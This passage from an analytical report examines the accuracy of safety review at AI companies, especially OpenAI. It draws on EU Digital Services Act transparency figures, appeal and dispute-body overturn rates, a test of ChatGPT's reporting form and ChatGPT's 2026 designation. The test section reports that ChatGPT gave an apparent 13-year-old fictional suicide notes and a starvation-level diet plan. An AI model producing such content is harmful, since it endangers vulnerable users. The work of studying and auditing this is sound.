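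The company also decides how easy it is to win an appeal. The European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain their disagreement or submit evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the second reviewer sees only what the first one saw, both can easily make the same mistake, and the reversal rate will understate how often reviewers are wrong.

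Changes over time are more useful than a single rate. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta had started removing more harmless posts, although it doesn't show how many. A similar jump in successful appeals against ChatGPT bans would be a good reason to ask OpenAI what had changed.

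### Appeals to an independent body

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body, which has no interest in defending the platform's decision. The results look much worse for the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, shows that the organisation disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of the 1,433 cases (70%) it reviewed where a platform had left up content reported as hate speech. The rate was highest for TikTok, at 83%, and lowest for YouTube, at 58%.

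These cases are even less typical than ordinary complaints. Three campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 cases about content left up that the Centre reviewed. The groups focus on hate speech, so they probably supplied most of the 1,433. Such groups know the rules well and have good reason to choose clear violations. For example, the Centre sided with the Slovak group digiQ in 84% of the group's cases.

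The choice of cases could greatly affect how often decisions are overturned. When people complained in the first half of 2025 that Meta had left up a Facebook post they had reported, Meta reversed its decision about 10% of the time. The Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook decisions of this kind that it reviewed. The Centre likely received much stronger cases, and Meta likely judges its own decisions too kindly, but the figures can't separate the two effects.

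Default decisions can distort the results further. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user without seeing it. It did so in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions. Counting these defaults as platform mistakes gives an overturn rate of 88%, compared with 59% for the cases the Centre reviewed. The 70% for hate speech excludes defaults, but broader totals may not. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025, and defaults probably explain much of that.

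User Rights, a German dispute body, has the same problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that it made 66% of its decisions on restricted content without the information it needed for a full review, and that it ruled for the user in nearly all of these. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but the Centre's figures support their findings.

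Account suspensions are the closest match to user bans by AI companies. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms sent enough material for a decision in fewer than 150 cases. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those.

Winning may not change anything either, because platforms must engage in good faith but don't have to follow the rulings. In User Rights cases, TikTok handled content in line with the outcome almost 90% of the time, and Meta's platforms did so about 13% of the time.

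The Centre doesn't cover ChatGPT, and sharing private chats would be harder than sharing public posts. In 2025 YouTube defended its refusal to send content by arguing that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and sent its first cases. A banned chatbot user could solve part of the privacy problem by agreeing to release the conversation.

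Appeals also reveal less about safety review of chatbot conversations than about social media moderation. Someone who reported a threatening post can appeal the decision to leave it up, but usually no one besides the user could have seen a threat made in a chatbot conversation.

### The argument for publishing precision and recall

Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, argues that transparency reports mostly contain the wrong figures. They include operational figures, such as removals and appeals, but hardly any evaluation figures, which require someone to judge whether the decisions were right. The most important evaluation figures are precision, which matters for free expression, and recall, which matters for safety.

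This demand dates back to at least 2019, when independent experts whom Facebook had commissioned to assess its reports asked it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. They also wanted it to publish appeal reversals, but not as the only measure of accuracy. Facebook gave a non-committal answer and argued that ambiguous cases would complicate precision and recall figures. According to Davy, it was already using those figures internally, and it had still not published them more than six years later.

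Facebook had a point about ambiguity, since research on hate speech shows that people often disagree even when they apply the same written rules. But a company can have three experts judge each sampled case and publish how often the experts disagree. If they disagree on 20% of cases, readers will know that a precision of 85% is a rough estimate. According to its 2025 report, Meta already checks random samples of its reviewers' decisions, so it could build on those checks.

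A better objection is that companies would try to improve the published number instead of the reviews. Reviewers can raise precision by upholding only the most obvious threats, so a company should also publish recall. A company could also narrow its policy until nearly every decision counts as correct, so outsiders need to see at least an outline of the policy and know when it changes.

The DSA has partly achieved this for software but not for people. It requires "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation, and the common format now has fields for precision and recall. For human moderators, the largest platforms report how many they have and which languages they cover. Meta's indicator is the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook content, the share varied by language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7%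 in Maltese. Meta admits that not every reversal is an error and not every error leads to a reversal. It gives no equivalent figure for its human reviewers.

Published accuracy figures can also be hard to reconcile with other data. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. Software handled 93.8% of the violating content, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. That implies about 2.5 million wrong automated removals, but Maynard's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions after complaints in the same period. Outsiders can't tell whether these figures conflict, because complaints can also concern things like suspended accounts.

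Davy blames the way the EU chose its metrics. During its 2020 consultation, the European Commission asked companies what they already published, and the final list closely resembled their answers. The metrics are written into the law, which makes them slow to change. Davy is more hopeful about the yearly risk assessments of the largest services and researchers' access to those services' internal data.

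Publishing precision and recall seems right for safety review too, provided the company includes the sample sizes. The recall estimate will be very uncertain because planned violence is so rare, but the public would still learn more from a wide range than from no estimate.

### Twenty reports and one reply

Outsiders can also test a company directly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one, including fictional suicide notes and a five-day plan for eating about 500 calories a day.

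The researchers then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days. The reply didn't identify which of the 20 reports it concerned or offer any next step.

This is a poor result for OpenAI, especially for reports that seemed to come from a child. However, all 20 reports came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations, so one fault or one decision to group them could explain all the missing replies. If they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for OpenAI's reply rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%, which is poor even at the upper end.

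A missing reply also doesn't prove that nobody read the report. OpenAI promises to tell people "as appropriate" whether it acted on their report, so it may act without replying. CCDH campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, and it sometimes told ChatGPT that the material was for a presentation. That matters for judging ChatGPT's answers but hardly excuses OpenAI for not replying.

The test's biggest limit for safety review is that the reports concerned harmful answers from a chatbot, not a dangerous user, and OpenAI may handle the two through separate teams. The test shows that one way of alerting the company worked badly for one apparent user, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers judge threats.

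A stronger version would send perhaps 200 reports from unconnected accounts over several months, in several languages, with some of them about harmless answers. OpenAI could then disclose what it decided about each report. Outsiders shouldn't test the response to violent users in the same way, because an invented murder plan could send police to someone's home. Only an auditor working with the company could run that test safely.

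### What OpenAI discloses about its reviewers

OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 consists of data tables and a short letter explaining them. In the letter, OpenAI writes that "human oversight" supplements its automated systems, but it doesn't mention how many people do this, which languages they read or how often they are wrong. OpenAI disclosed a little more in its 2024 report, where it said that internal experts regularly review the performance of the people who judge violations and give them more training when they find a pattern of mistakes. So the company must have some idea of its reviewers' accuracy, but it published no results.

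The letter is useful mainly for avoiding misreadings of the tables. OpenAI files warnings to users under the category for suspending a service, so a reader who took that category literally would overestimate how many users it had suspended. If OpenAI takes two measures against one piece of content, it counts both. It lists user reports under the reason the user chose, even if it acted on them for another reason.

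OpenAI's transparency page also has counts of government data requests and child-safety reports, but no accuracy figures for human review.

### What changes in January 2027

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the serious risks its service poses to society, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It must also publish transparency reports twice a year instead of once. Its figures for the first half of 2027 would be due by the end of August, on the timetable in Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

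It is uncertain how much of this will apply to safety review. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which many conversations never use. They compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. But OpenAI must also consider "related systems" when it assesses risks, and they think the chat function may count as one. If it does, risks to public security, minors and mental well-being would be relevant to how OpenAI reviews flagged chats.

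The designation may not require a company to disclose the most basic figure, the number of reviewers, because the DSA's duty to report moderators by language appears to cover very large platforms but not search engines. Approved researchers may have a better chance of getting information, since they can request data to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The results of the company's tests on reviewers would be an obvious request.

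OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other dangers. It will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figure, such as the number of referrals by country, banned accounts or reviewers' errors.

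The examples could still be valuable if OpenAI includes difficult ones. A report with five foiled attacks would show that referrals sometimes work, but readers would learn much more about the quality of the review from one wrongly dismissed threat and one mistaken police visit, with an explanation of what went wrong in each.

### Whether outside audits will help

The EU requires very large services to have an outside audit every year, but the public can wait a long time for the results. KPMG (2026) found that Temu and XNXX.com, which the Commission designated as very large services in mid-2024, had published no audit report by December 2025. ChatGPT's first audit report may not appear until 2028.

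In the United States, the White House accord of September 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 also provide for outside audits of AI companies. It is unclear whether either will cover safety review. An auditor could confirm that a company has a safety policy, a trained team and a sensible organization chart without reading any of the conversations whose flags were dismissed.

To judge the reviewers, an auditor would need to run the accuracy tests described earlier, with independent experts and planted cases. The auditor would have to read private conversations, and should face the same limits on access as the reviewers. A few hundred redacted cases, read on the company's own machines, would be enough for a useful estimate of how many bans are wrong.

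### Figures to ask for

A company could publish all of the following without revealing anyone's conversation or helping attackers much. Each figure needs a sample size or a total beside it, and preferably an auditor's confirmation.

| Figure | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of upheld flags that independent experts also uphold | Reviewers punish harmless users |
| Share of planted threats that reviewers dismiss | Reviewers miss real threats |
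| Threats found in a sample of unflagged conversations | The detector misses too much, perhaps because the company raised the threshold to save staff |
| Waiting time for the slowest 5% of flags, and the number closed unread | The team is overloaded |
| Agreement between two reviewers, by language | The rules are vague, or the team is weak in some languages |
| Bans, appeals and reversals, separately for human and automated decisions | People or software ban users carelessly |
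| Referrals that investigators recommended, managers rejected and police found baseless | The threshold is wrong, or managers overrule good advice |
| Improper look-ups found, and the share of access records checked | Staff snoop, or nobody is looking for it |
| Share of reviewers who leave within a year | The work or the conditions wear people out |

If a company will publish only one of these figures, it should be the share of planted threats that reviewers dismiss, because appeals can't reveal those mistakes. An outsider should choose the test cases, because a company that picks its own could make them too easy.
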